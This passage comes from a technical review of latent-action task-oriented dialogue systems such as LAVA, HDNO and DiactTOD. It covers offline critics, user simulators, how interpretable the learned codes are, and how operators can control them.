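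The critic learns from one recorded turn at a time. It compares its estimate for the clerk's reply with a target built from the following turn:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q'\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under evaluation, $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and the reward $r$ is 1 at the end of a successful dialogue and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimate for the system's reply at the next turn is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for the current turn is 0.54. The system's final score is the critic's average estimate over the opening turns of the test dialogues.

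The important difference between the critic and the standard score is the dialogue history they use. When the critic scores a reply at turn 5, the first four replies in the history are the clerk's, so the user's lines fit them. The standard script combines all of the system's own replies with the recorded user's lines and ignores any contradictions. In one printed dialogue, LAVA generates a reply saying that a hotel room has been booked, with a reference number, and the recorded user then asks it to reserve the room. The script counts this dialogue as a success, while the critic's estimate falls from 0.473 at the first turn to 0.416 at the last.

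But the critic has to score replies that no clerk gave, and networks can greatly overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. A policy trained to maximize the critic's score would favor these overestimated actions. To counter this, Lubis and colleagues ran the critic several times with random parts switched off and kept the lowest estimate.

They also kept the policy near the data, using a Gaussian multitask version of LAVA with an existing method called PLAS (policy in the latent action space). PLAS relies on the standard normal prior: latent values near zero should decode into the kind of reply the clerks gave, so it can, for example, confine each coordinate to a fixed interval around zero. The policy outputs a single latent action $\hat z$ instead of sampling one. In effect, training increases

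$$Q(s,\hat z)-\mathrm{MSE}(\hat z,z)$$

where $z$ is the latent action that the autoencoder assigns to the clerk's reply, and the second term is the mean squared distance between the two. A further penalty lowers the critic's targets when the policy strays from the clerk's latent action at the next turn.

All this requires an autoencoder that can reliably convert a reply into a latent action and back. The earlier training schedule, with one autoencoding step for every ten steps of reply generation, only anchored the latent space occasionally. Lubis and colleagues instead trained both tasks at every step, then gave the autoencoder extra training.

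Averaged over five runs, the new method raised success from 52.0% to 67.5% on the corpus and from 31.9% to 39.4% with a simulated user. Neither score was its training reward, but the team used corpus success to choose which checkpoint to keep. BLEU fell from 0.17 to 0.14, a smaller drop than in 2020.

### What people made of it

In the 2022 study, crowd workers then held 400 conversations with each of four systems and reported whether they had achieved their goal. Two of the systems do not use latent actions: AuGPT, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, and HDSA, which predicts dialogue acts explicitly.

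| System | Corpus success | Critic | Simulated-user success | Human-reported success | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 52.5 | 83.3% | 90.8% | 4.34 |
| LAVA with PLAS | 73.4% | 51.8 | 45.3% | 63.0% | 3.34 |
| LAVA, informed prior | 94.8% | 49.0 | 40.0% | 63.3% | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 49.0 | 25.9% | 55.3% | 3.09 |

The model with the record corpus score satisfied fewer than two thirds of its users. AuGPT had the lowest corpus score but did best with users by a wide margin. It was built on a large pre-trained model, trained on additional dialogue collections, and needed no separate tracker, so its lead does not show that latent actions themselves are worse. The two LAVA models are a cleaner comparison, since their corpus scores differ by 21 points but their results with users were nearly the same.

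Lubis and colleagues concluded that the critic agrees strongly with human judgement. They gave its agreement with human-reported success as 0.755, compared with −0.460 for corpus success and 0.991 for success with the simulated user. They label these figures Fleiss' kappa, but the values match Pearson correlations across the four systems. Four systems are very few, and one of them, AuGPT, heavily influences the result. Without it, the critic's correlation falls to 0.46 and that of corpus success rises to 0.48, while the simulated user's is still 0.96.

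The critic's estimates are also hard to interpret as success rates. The clerks scored only 52.7, barely more than AuGPT. LAVA's informed-prior model scored level with HDSA, though the success rate people reported was eight points higher with LAVA. The critic's main advantage is that a new corpus needs no new simulator. Where a simulated user was available, it was a better predictor than the critic of how people would respond.

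### Fixed histories and simulated users since then

Some benchmarks for language-model agents still fix the conversation in advance. *CONFETTI* (2025) tests each turn after a correct history, and notes that a model can learn from the correct earlier turns and score too high on later ones. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the same problem as the LAVA critic, which is that recordings of one system give severely biased evidence about another. It trains a model of the environment and uses it to simulate the new agent's conversations.

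Most interactive tests now use a large language model as the user. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses simulated users who are difficult but keep to their goals, on both MultiWOZ and tau-bench. In tau-bench, agents serve customers and can change records. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for human evaluation.

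Other studies have found larger gaps. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model simulating the user, and an agent's success rate moved by up to nine percentage points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that asks too few questions, as LAVA did, would have an easier task with them than with people.

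## Training the policy and the generator in turn (HDNO, 2020)

LaRL and LAVA kept their decoders frozen during reinforcement learning, so reward could change which latent action the system picked but not how the decoder put that action into words. HDNO uses reward to train both the policy and the decoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed it to raise task success without damaging the language (*Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator*, 2020). They also reported that its latent actions form groups with recognisable meanings. However, the effect of a latent action can change as the decoder keeps learning.

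### Replies as options

HDNO borrows the option framework from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system makes decisions on more than one timescale. An option is a course of action that takes many small steps. It is defined by the situations in which it may start, a policy for choosing the steps, and a rule for when to stop. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot with skills such as "reach the stairs", each of which involves applying many forces at the joints. People can follow a list of skills more easily than a list of forces, but not every hierarchical method learns behaviour that people can interpret.

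In HDNO, the latent action is the option and each word is a small step. The policy draws 200 numbers, as in LaRL's Gaussian version. The decoder, which Wang and colleagues call the generator, then writes words until it produces an end marker. The generator receives the context as well as the latent action, to fit the option framework.

Reward trains the two parts through separate gradients. The policy's gradient is the same as LaRL's. The generator's is the word-level gradient with the latent action as an extra input:

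$$\nabla_\nu J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_j R_{tj}\,\nabla_\nu\log p_\nu(w_{tj}|w_{<tj},z_t,c_t)\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ stands for the generator's parameters. HDNO therefore brings back the kind of training that LaRL was meant to replace.

Before this stage, HDNO trains on the clerks' replies with LaRL's lite ELBO, which can favour blurred codes. HDNO's generator can get the user's request from the context, whereas LaRL's decoder could get it only through the latent action. An HDNO model whose latent action carries no information can therefore reach the best possible score. A trained network may stay far from this extreme, especially since the weight of the lite ELBO's penalty was only 0.01 on MultiWOZ 2.0.

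### Why the updates alternate

Wang and colleagues treat the policy and the generator as two players with a shared reward. Their training rule is inspired by fictitious play, a game theory method in which each player responds to what the other has done so far. HDNO updates the policy after one sampled dialogue and the generator after the next. Wang and colleagues expected each generator update to repair any damage the preceding policy update had done to the language.

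An invented system with two codes shows what can go wrong when the policy and the generator change at the same time. Half the users want a booking, which the system should confirm, and half make a vague request, which it should answer with a question. The policy picks code 1 for 60% of the booking requests and 40% of the vague ones, and code 2 for the rest. The generator produces a confirmation 40% of the time from code 1 and 60% of the time from code 2, and otherwise asks a question. Each reply of the right kind earns one point, so the average reward is 0.48.

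The generator confirms more often when given code 2, so the policy would improve most by choosing code 2 for every booking request and code 1 for every vague request. But the policy currently chooses code 1 more often for booking requests, so the generator would improve most by always confirming when given code 1 and always asking a question when given code 2.

| Average reward | Generator unchanged | Generator changed |
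|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Policy changed | 0.60 | 0 |

Either change alone helps, but together they produce the wrong reply every time. More generally, the paper's first proposition states that simultaneous updates do not always improve the expected return, and that the two parts may never reach a local maximum. The second states that alternating updates steadily improve the return and converge to a local maximum, provided that rewards are bounded and enough dialogues are sampled to estimate the return accurately.

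The second proof establishes less than this. It assumes that no update lowers the return, so the return must converge because it has an upper limit. But it could converge to a value below a local maximum if the steps shrink too quickly. In practice, HDNO also estimates each update from a single dialogue, which makes the estimate noisy. The theory doesn't rule out simultaneous updates either, since both gradients are gradients of the return and small enough steps along both would normally raise it.

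### Rewarding probable words

Task success provides a reward only at the end of a dialogue and does not depend on grammar. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for every word, using a language model $D$ that they had trained on the clerks' replies:

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{success}}+\alpha\log D(w_j|w_{j-1})$$

If $D$ assigns "leaves" a probability of 0.3 after a train's ID, the reward for that word is −1.2. If it assigns a second train ID a probability of 0.001, the reward for the repetition is −6.9. This discourages the strings of placeholders that can result from rewarding success alone.

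*Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* warns that adding a coherence measure to the reward creates the problem of scaling it against task success. Wang and colleagues handled this by standardising both rewards before combining them. The results then hardly depended on $\alpha$. BLEU stayed between 18.5 and 19.0 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.0001 to 0.005.

However, the language-model reward contributed little. With success as the only reward, HDNO had a success rate of 84.2% and a BLEU score of 18.51, compared with 84.7% and 18.85 for the full reward. Other factors must have done more to keep the language from degrading, possibly the generator's access to the context and the short reinforcement stage, which on MultiWOZ 2.0 was a single pass through the training dialogues.

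### LaRL's success rate with better language

Wang and colleagues retrained the competing systems from their public code and scored them all with the updated MultiWOZ script. These are the results on MultiWOZ 2.0:

| System | Inform rate | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' replies | 91.0% | 82.7% | – |
| Word-level model after RL | 90.3% | 86.6% | 14.1 |
| LaRL | 93.5% | 85.0% | 12.0 |
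| HDSA, no RL | 88.9% | 73.4% | 23.2 |
| HDNO, imitation only | 69.5% | 62.0% | 19.1 |
| HDNO, simultaneous updates | 83.2% | 73.5% | 19.8 |
| HDNO, alternating updates | 96.4% | 84.7% | 18.9 |

HDNO matched LaRL's success rate, and its BLEU score was almost seven points higher. On MultiWOZ 2.1, its success rate was slightly lower than LaRL's (83.0% against 85.3%), but its BLEU score was again clearly higher. In an independent evaluation, Nekvinda and Dušek measured similar scores for the model trained on MultiWOZ 2.1 (83.4% success and 17.8 BLEU).

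Wang and colleagues updated the policy and the generator in turn partly to protect the quality of the generated language, but the version with simultaneous updates had the higher BLEU score. Alternation helped with task success instead, which was 11 points higher than with simultaneous updates. They took this as support for their propositions, though the word-level model updates all its parameters at once and had the highest success rate in the table.

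The table includes no results with a frozen generator, which would have isolated the effect of the latent action. If updating only the policy had raised success well above 62.0%, that would have shown that the latent action influences the replies. When the generator is also trained, it could produce the whole gain by itself.

Wang and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate replies from 31 randomly chosen turns, on scales of 1 to 5 for fluency and for appropriateness to the context. HDNO did best, with a particularly large lead over LaRL on appropriateness. In one dialogue printed in the paper, a user asks for a taxi and LaRL claims to have booked one three times in a row, the first two times before the user has named a destination. HDNO asks for the departure time, then the destination, and then books. However, ratings of single turns don't measure how well a whole conversation would go,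 and the comparison they described did not include HDSA, whose language they thought might be more fluent than HDNO's.

### Eight clusters, twenty-four replies

To find out what the latent actions meant, Wang and colleagues divided them into eight clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They drew the clusters on a flat map and printed three randomly chosen replies for each. Then they named the clusters themselves:

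- goodbye (two clusters)
- booking trains
- giving database results
- recommending
- reporting a failed booking
- reporting a completed booking
- requesting more information

They wrote that these meanings were "highly correlated" with MultiWOZ's hand-written dialogue acts, and that latent acts might replace such labels without any loss of explainability. They did not calculate a correlation. The names resemble several of the 13 act types, but the one for booking trains combines an act with a domain, and acts such as offering the user a choice have no matching cluster.

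Three replies are also too few to establish what a cluster contains. If only 60% of the replies in a cluster performed the same act, three random replies would all perform it about one time in five. The method always returns eight clusters, even for evenly scattered points, so getting eight is not evidence that the model learned eight kinds of move.

The clusters may look tidy partly because HDNO's replies vary so little. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 103 different words and placeholders in its replies to the test dialogues, and 315 different three-word sequences, about 1.2% of the clerks' total. Its language was the least varied of the 13 systems they compared. A cluster of nearly identical farewells is easy to name, but it is little evidence of whether the latent space can organise a more varied set of replies.

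Wang and colleagues found it hard to see any meaning in LaRL's clusters. They noted that LaRL often produced identical latent actions, so many points on its map overlapped. The overlap makes the map harder to read, but it does not by itself mean the codes are harder to interpret.

Blind labelling would have made the comparison fairer. Annotators could read, say, 30 replies from each HDNO and LaRL cluster in random order, without knowing which system produced them, and name each cluster. A second group could then use only those names to sort new replies into clusters. If they succeeded much more often for HDNO, its clusters would be more readable to people who had not built the system.

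Agreement between annotators would show whether the names are clear enough to use. Suppose two people sort replies by the eight names and agree on 80% of them, when chance alone would produce 20% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is then (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75. A low kappa would mean that annotators can't reliably tell apart categories such as "recommending" and "giving database results".

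Even perfect agreement would show only that the latent actions form groups, as with LAVA's cluster scores. To test control by intervention, one could force HDNO to use latent actions from the cluster for requesting information in several hundred contexts where a question makes sense, then compare how many questions it generates with how many it generates under random latent actions. If the counts were equal, the cluster's name would describe the user's situation and give an operator no control.

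### When a latent action changes its meaning

HDNO trains the generator, so the codes are no longer guaranteed the stable meanings they would have with a frozen decoder. In the invented two-code system, if the policy changes first, the generator does best by always confirming when it receives code 2. If the generator changes first, it learns to always confirm when it receives code 1, and the policy then learns to use code 1 for bookings. Both orders reach the full reward of 1, but the codes end up with opposite meanings.

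A generator that also receives the context can even earn the full reward without using the code. These solutions all earn the same reward, so names given to the latent actions after imitation learning could be wrong after reinforcement learning.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with a similar shift. When the lower level changes, old records no longer show what a high-level action does. The paper's method replaces each recorded high-level action with one that is likely to produce the recorded behaviour under the current lower level. Names for HDNO's clusters would need a similar update as training continues.

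Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, compared frozen and trainable lower levels. In a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot, one network chose latent actions that steered a second, pre-trained network towards coloured targets. When the second network was frozen, the latent actions came to represent targets and changed when the agent moved on to a new one. When both networks trained together, the latent action in most settings changed only once, at the very start. Reinforcement learning after this joint training almost never succeeded.

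The joint training in that experiment used imitation, so it resembles HDNO's first stage more than its alternating updates. Kobayashi and colleagues also write that option-critic, an earlier method for learning options from reward, often produces degenerate options. HDNO relies on the gradient theorem behind option-critic. HDNO's single pass of reinforcement learning may have been too short for much drift, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it. One could measure it by decoding the same latent actions in the same contexts before and after reinforcement learning and counting how often the dialogue act changes.

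Even stable clusters would not give an operator separate controls for features such as the act and the domain. Wang and colleagues left disentangling the factors of a latent action to future work. They did weight the divergence term to control disentanglement, an idea from image models, but those models typically use weights above 1 to separate the factors, while HDNO used 0.01 and 0.001.

The following year, Jeon and Lee (2021) returned to explicit system actions in *DORA*, arguing that people can interpret and control these but not latent ones. Their policy generates the action as a sequence of words before the reply, and they train it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. They reported gains in success rate of 6.6 points on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 10.9 on MultiWOZ 2.1, so making actions readable did not require sacrificing task success.

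## Readable codes learned without reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues named HDNO's clusters themselves. Two years earlier, Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi had used a stricter test, in which experts named the codes and crowd workers checked the names on new sentences. Their system learned only by imitation, as did Hudeček and Dušek's 2022 model and DiactTOD (2023). Interpretable actions were a main goal of all three systems, so they give an idea of how readable codes can become and what trade-offs that involves.

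### Putting information back into the code

The ordinary ELBO penalises any information that a code carries about the reply, which encourages posterior collapse. Zhao and colleagues removed this penalty by adding the mutual information between code and reply to the objective:

$$\text{ELBO}+I(Z;X)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)p(x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\,]$$

As before, $q(z)$ is the average of the inference network's estimates. The prior $p(z)$ is uniform, so the remaining penalty only requires the model to use all its codes about equally often.

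Suppose a corpus contains two equally common replies, a question and a booking offer. A collapsed model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its reconstruction term is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and its penalty is zero. A model with one code per reply reconstructs perfectly and scores 0 on that term, but the ordinary ELBO subtracts 0.69 for the information in the code, so both models score −0.69 overall. The new objective subtracts nothing from the second model because it uses both codes equally often, so that model scores 0 while the collapsed model still scores −0.69.

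Computing $q(z)$ exactly would require a pass through the whole corpus for every update, so the researchers averaged over a small batch of sentences instead. A batch of one brings back the old penalty, and the benefit levelled off at a batch size of about 30. On newspaper text, the new objective lowered perplexity from 70.8 to 52.5 and raised mutual information from 0.29 to 1.18. With the ordinary ELBO, the model's codes carried no information until the researchers added two workarounds.

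The objective rewards any information about the reply, including wording details unrelated to the dialogue act. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained a second kind of code to predict the sentences before and after the current one. "Can I get a restaurant" and "I am looking for a restaurant" tend to be surrounded by similar sentences, so they can share a code despite their different wording. Yarats and Lewis had used a similar idea in their negotiation game.

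### Experts name the codes, crowd workers check them

For the tests of meaning, each code combined three variables with five possible values each, so at most 125 codes were possible. The test data were everyday conversations (Daily Dialog), telephone calls (Switchboard), and requests to an in-car assistant about navigation, weather and appointments (the Stanford Multi-Domain dataset, or SMD).

| Test | Codes from the sentence | Codes from its neighbours |
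|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity with 5 acts, Daily Dialog | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Homogeneity with 42 acts, Switchboard | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| New sentences that match the code's name, SMD | 71.3% | 74.9% |
| Policy predicts the code of the assistant's turn, SMD | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Attribute accuracy, SMD | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Attribute accuracy, Switchboard | 84.7% | 57.3% |

Neither kind of code was better at grouping acts on both datasets. The researchers suggested that Switchboard's 42 acts are more finely divided and depend more on the words themselves. They did not report scores for randomly assigned codes, so it is hard to tell how far above chance the lower figures are.

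The human study is more informative. Two experts read five random sentences from each code and gave the code a name, such as "ask schedule info". Five crowd workers then received the name with five different sentences from the same code, plus some that did not belong, and selected the ones that fitted the name. They selected about three quarters of the new sentences from the code, with moderate agreement (kappa of about 0.5). This is evidence that a person who knows only a code's name can usually predict what kind of sentence it contains. But people wrote the sentences, many of them as the user in the dialogue, so the study did not test the names on generated replies.

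Attribute accuracy measures how often the inference network recovers the policy's code from a generated reply. On Switchboard, the penalty for mismatched replies raised this score from 84.7% to 94.6% for codes learned from the sentence. However, the same inference network calculated both the penalty and the score, so the decoder may partly have learned to produce replies that this particular network classifies correctly. Crowd workers could have provided an independent check by matching the generated replies to the names experts gave the codes.

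The policy's high accuracy with codes learned from neighbouring sentences also has two possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues attributed it to the codes' broader categories, which are easier to predict. When a user asked "Where does my friend live?", the policy gave the code for location information a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.34 for the equivalent code learned from the sentence alone. The accuracy could also be high because a code that has to predict the previous sentence must store something about the situation, which is already available to the policy in the context.

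### Separate treatment for the user and the system

Hudeček and Dušek measured whether their system completed tasks, which Zhao and colleagues had not done. Their model is a variational recurrent network, in which a recurrent network carries a running summary of the conversation and each turn has its own small variational autoencoder. It can also look up information in a database.

Earlier models of this type handled both speakers' turns in the same way. Hudeček and Dušek gave the user's turns an ordinary autoencoder that produces a continuous vector, and reserved discrete codes for the system's turns. At turn $t$, the policy computes the code probabilities from the summary $h_t$ and the vector $u_t$ for the user's sentence. The chosen codes $z_t$ set the decoder's starting state, and the network updates its summary:

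$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{RNN}\big([u_t,\varphi(z_t)],\,h_t\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ turns the codes into a vector. The researchers tried between one and twelve variables, each with twenty values. They normally used ten variables, the same number as LaRL.

Database lookups appear as extra turns. If a user asks for a moderately priced Italian restaurant, the system first produces "query italian moderate". The database result arrives in place of the user's next line, and the system replies to it. On average, about 24% of turns needed a query. These queries are the only supervision besides the text itself, and a call centre could take them from its logs. Hudeček and Dušek had no such logs, so they used simple rules to reconstruct the queries from the datasets' annotations.

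They compared two versions, one whose decoder depends on the codes and one whose decoder also uses attention to look back at individual words in the user's line or the database result. VHRED is an older dialogue model with continuous latent variables. Except for the fully supervised models, all the models in this table learned from text and database queries alone.

| | CamRest676 | SMD | MultiWOZ |
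|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, VHRED | 8.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| BLEU, GPT-2 | 13.9 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| BLEU, codes without attention | 15.1 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| BLEU, codes with attention | 17.1 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| BLEU, best fully supervised system | 25.5 | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| Correct entity, codes without attention | 24% | – | 5% |
| Correct entity, codes with attention | 81% | – | 8% |

The model outperformed others with the same supervision but completed few tasks. Without attention, it succeeded in 28% of CamRest676 dialogues and 10% of MultiWOZ dialogues, while a fully supervised system reached 73% and 85%. It often recognised the type of constraint the user had given but got the value wrong. In one published example, it sent the correct query and received the details of Pizza Express but recommended Pizza Hut.

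### From ten numbers to an act

An invented example shows how the decision tree of Hudeček and Dušek gets from a code to an act. Suppose 100 replies consist of 40 restaurant offers, 40 replies that give details such as a phone number, and 20 requests for a preference. The tree-building algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that separates the acts best, as measured by Gini impurity:

$$G=1-\sum_a p_a^2$$

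Here $p_a$ is the share of replies with act $a$. The impurity is 0 when all replies in a group have the same act. For the full set it is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64.

The algorithm tries every variable and value, and finds that "Is variable 4 equal to 7?" works best. The 30 replies with that value have an impurity of 0.18 and the other 70 have 0.60, for a weighted average of 0.48. It then splits the 70 with "Is variable 9 equal to 2?", which leaves three groups:

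| Group | Offers | Gives details | Requests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 4 is 7 | 3 | 27 | 0 | gives details |
| Variable 4 is not 7, variable 9 is 2 | 34 | 4 | 2 | offer |
| Variable 4 is not 7, variable 9 is not 2 | 3 | 9 | 18 | request |

If the log contains the code 3-11-0-12-5-5-18-1-2-7, variable 4 is 12, so the answer to the first question is no. Variable 9 is 2, so the tree labels the code an offer. The label depends on only two of the ten numbers, and an analyst can see which two. In this example, the tree assigns the right act to 79 of the 100 replies.

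The real tree identified 75.3% of acts on CamRest676, compared with 41.7% for always guessing the most common act and 65.0% for a tree using GPT-2's internal representations. A version small enough to print, limited to four levels of questions, still identified 73%. On MultiWOZ, the full tree identified 69.1% of acts and 70.4% of domains.

Hudeček and Dušek also had an expert read replies from the validation data alongside their codes and assign an act by hand to each complete row of numbers. These labels identified 58.7% of acts on the CamRest676 test data. The expert could not assign meanings to individual variables, so a label for one row did not help with another row that differed only in one irrelevant number.

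On CamRest676, the codes grouped replies by dialogue act better than clusters of ready-made sentence vectors did, with a homogeneity of 0.65 compared with 0.45. On MultiWOZ the two were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.33, so a developer who only wanted to sort replies by act could have used the ready-made vectors there.

### Correct restaurants or readable codes

Attention more than tripled the share of correct entities on CamRest676, because names and phone numbers no longer had to pass through the codes. It also lowered the tree's accuracy from 75.3% to 61.6%. Hudeček and Dušek explained that attention lets the decoder bypass the latent variables.

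On MultiWOZ, the mutual information between the codes and the generated text dropped from 0.27 to 0.05 with attention, so the codes had little connection with what the system wrote. But the tree's accuracy for acts hardly changed, from 69.1% to 66.4%. The acts appear to be those of the clerks' recorded replies, since MultiWOZ has no labels for generated text. If so, the codes largely recorded which act the situation called for, and the decoder got that information elsewhere. An operator would probably have little success using the tree to steer this system. Hudeček and Dušek did not test interventions, and they warned that the system was "very hard to control".

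Using fewer codes is another way to make a system readable, and it lowers BLEU scores less than one might expect. On CamRest676 text with placeholders, a version with one variable, and therefore twenty codes, scored 25.2, compared with 29.8 for a version with twelve variables. LIDM's best score on such text was 24.6. The researchers did not report how well the twenty codes predicted acts.

*Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models* (Madan, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) took this approach further. Its system, LSTN, has between 8 and 128 codes. It chooses each code based on the previous code and the user's latest sentence, and gives the decoder only that code. A developer can therefore print the ten most likely replies for every code once, before deployment, and see the system's full range of replies. LSTN's BLEU score averaged 26.8 over seven test sets, compared with 31.9 for HRED,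 which has no discrete codes.

Madan and colleagues investigated where the loss came from by using each test reply to pick the best of 32 codes for it. The average rose to 36.4. No live system could choose this way, but the result suggests that more of LSTN's loss came from choosing the wrong code than from having too few codes. The text had placeholders for names and values, so the codes did not need to store those details.

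### Acts described in words

*DiactTOD* (Wu, Gung and colleagues, 2023) starts from human labels instead of looking for meaning in learned codes. Its latent action is a vector that Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, computes from the written description of a dialogue act. Datasets often have different names for the same act, but descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system can learn from several datasets at once.

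This approach requires far more supervision. For pre-training, Wu and colleagues combined four datasets with act labels, containing about 666,000 utterances in total. They added a fifth dataset of about 356,000 unlabelled utterances, using the text of the reply in place of the act description. The policy learns to minimise the squared distance between its output $\hat z$ and the vector $z$ of the correct act. The decoder learns to write the reply from $z$ and the context.

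In use, the system has a table $S$ of permitted acts and combinations of acts, and picks the entry closest to the policy's output:

$$z'=\arg\min_{z\in S}\|z-\hat z\|$$

An operator sets an act by removing entries from this table. Suppose the policy's output is 0.2 away from "offer booking", 0.5 from "request area and inform price" and 0.9 from "request area". The system would normally offer a booking. If the operator keeps only entries that request the area, the system chooses the one that also gives the price, because it is the closest remaining entry. The operator can require one part of the reply and leave the rest to the policy.

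The control experiments used handwritten rules, which Wu and colleagues based on MultiWOZ's inform and success measures. The rules removed table entries that lacked requests or information relevant to the user's goal.

| Version | Inform rate | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.5% | 84.2% | 17.5 |
| Without pre-training | 87.7% | 78.9% | 19.7 |
| Without pre-training or control | 84.9% | 76.2% | 19.8 |
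| Full system, given the clerk's act | 93.0% | 89.6% | 29.6 |
| Not trained on MultiWOZ | 94.6% | 71.4% | 4.2 |
| Not trained on MultiWOZ, without control | 93.8% | 55.4% | 6.6 |

Control raised the success rate by 16 points for the version never trained on MultiWOZ, but by less than 3 points for the fine-tuned version without pre-training. These gains show that filtering the table changes the replies. But the same measures were used to guide the rules and to score the result, and corpus success favours greedy systems.

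The row with the clerk's act is better evidence that the latent action influences the wording. When the researchers supplied the act that the clerk had actually performed, BLEU rose by about 12 points, so the decoder must have used it. This is only part of an intervention test, because the supplied act always suited the context and nobody counted how often "request area" produced a question about the area. Wu and colleagues printed an example in which different acts lead to different replies in the same context, but a count over a few hundred contexts would have settled whether the act reliably controls the reply.

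The system succeeded in 90.2% of dialogues when it was given the correct constraints instead of having to track them. Under the same scoring script, this is higher than HDNO's success rate but lower than LAVA's. A system with act labels and a large pre-trained model can therefore get good corpus scores without reinforcement learning.

### Where a code's name comes from

Each of DiactTOD's latent actions begins as a description, so it already has a name. This is the most reliable method, but it cannot discover acts missing from the label set. Wu and colleagues listed the need for a predefined set of acts as one of its limitations.

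*Generalizable and Explainable Dialogue Generation via Explicit Action Learning* (Huang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that learns to express system actions in language without action labels. It outperformed latent-action systems on MultiWOZ, but it still needs labels for the user's constraints, which help it learn compact descriptions.

If a code has no name, someone has to read examples to give it one, and a large language model can now do this. *Dialog2Flow* (2024) describes asking GPT-4o to give a cluster of sentences a short name that leaves out specific places and quantities. Naming 125 codes this way would take minutes. But a name can sound right even when the cluster is mixed, so the names still need the kind of check that Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi's crowd workers provided, with new sentences and some that do not belong. A decision tree is more useful when a code has many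 variables, because it identifies the ones that matter, but it needs examples with known acts.

| | Labels needed to train | Strongest evidence | Task success on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi | none | prediction: 75% of new sentences matched the names | not measured |
| Hudeček and Dušek | database queries | prediction: tree named 75% of acts on CamRest676 and 69% on MultiWOZ | 10% |
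| DiactTOD | dialogue acts and user constraints | partial intervention: supplied acts changed the replies | 84% |

The results in the last column reflect differences in model and evaluation as well as the value of labels. DiactTOD builds on T5, a pre-trained language model, while Hudeček and Dušek deliberately used a small recurrent network of about 7 million parameters. They also used their own approximation of success, because their model does not track constraints at every turn.

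### Adding a reward afterwards

These systems could be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, since people have already examined their codes. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi proposed this in 2018 as a way to adapt the policy, and Wu and colleagues suggested it in 2023 as an alternative to handwritten rules. But no published dialogue study up to late 2026 appears to have named a set of codes, applied reinforcement learning, and then checked whether the names still fit.

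Lubis and colleagues came closest by scoring LAVA's clusters before and after reinforcement learning, but those clusters had no names to recheck. In *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to codes discovered from conversations. They illustrated the codes with clusters of human utterances, used those clusters to validate the discovery stage, and left better explanations to future work.

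Outside dialogue, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, tried to keep codes readable during reinforcement learning itself. Their language model solves mathematics problems by writing a short sequence of codes, from a codebook of 10,000, in place of written reasoning. A separate decoder translates the codes into text. Reinforcement learning changes the language model but leaves the codebook and decoder frozen, so the same sequence always has the same translation.

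Even with a frozen translator, the language model may stop using the codes in the way the translation suggests. Chang and colleagues therefore added a reward for useful translations. The system receives this extra reward if a second, frozen language model reaches the correct answer from the problem and the translated reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, removing this reward lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 59.6%.

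The evidence for readability consists of case studies. In one, the translation gives a runner's distance in miles instead of metres, but the arithmetic leads to the right answer. The researchers did not count how often such errors occur, or compare translations from before and after reinforcement learning. The second model could also solve some problems from the question alone, so its correct answers do not prove that the translations are accurate.

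*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares a language model's internal features before and after reinforcement learning. It applies the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features, at 13 points during training. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in later layers. A dialogue researcher could track each code in the same way. However, the comparison measures how active each feature is on average, which is like counting how often a policy picks each code. Those counts don't show whether a code's meaning has changed.

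Ordinary words can change their meaning under reinforcement learning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives an example in which a small model's reasoning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. DiactTOD's labels could also change meaning if its decoder were trained with reinforcement learning. The log might still contain "request area" after the system had learned to respond to that label by recommending a restaurant.

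## Open-domain conversation: control through the reward

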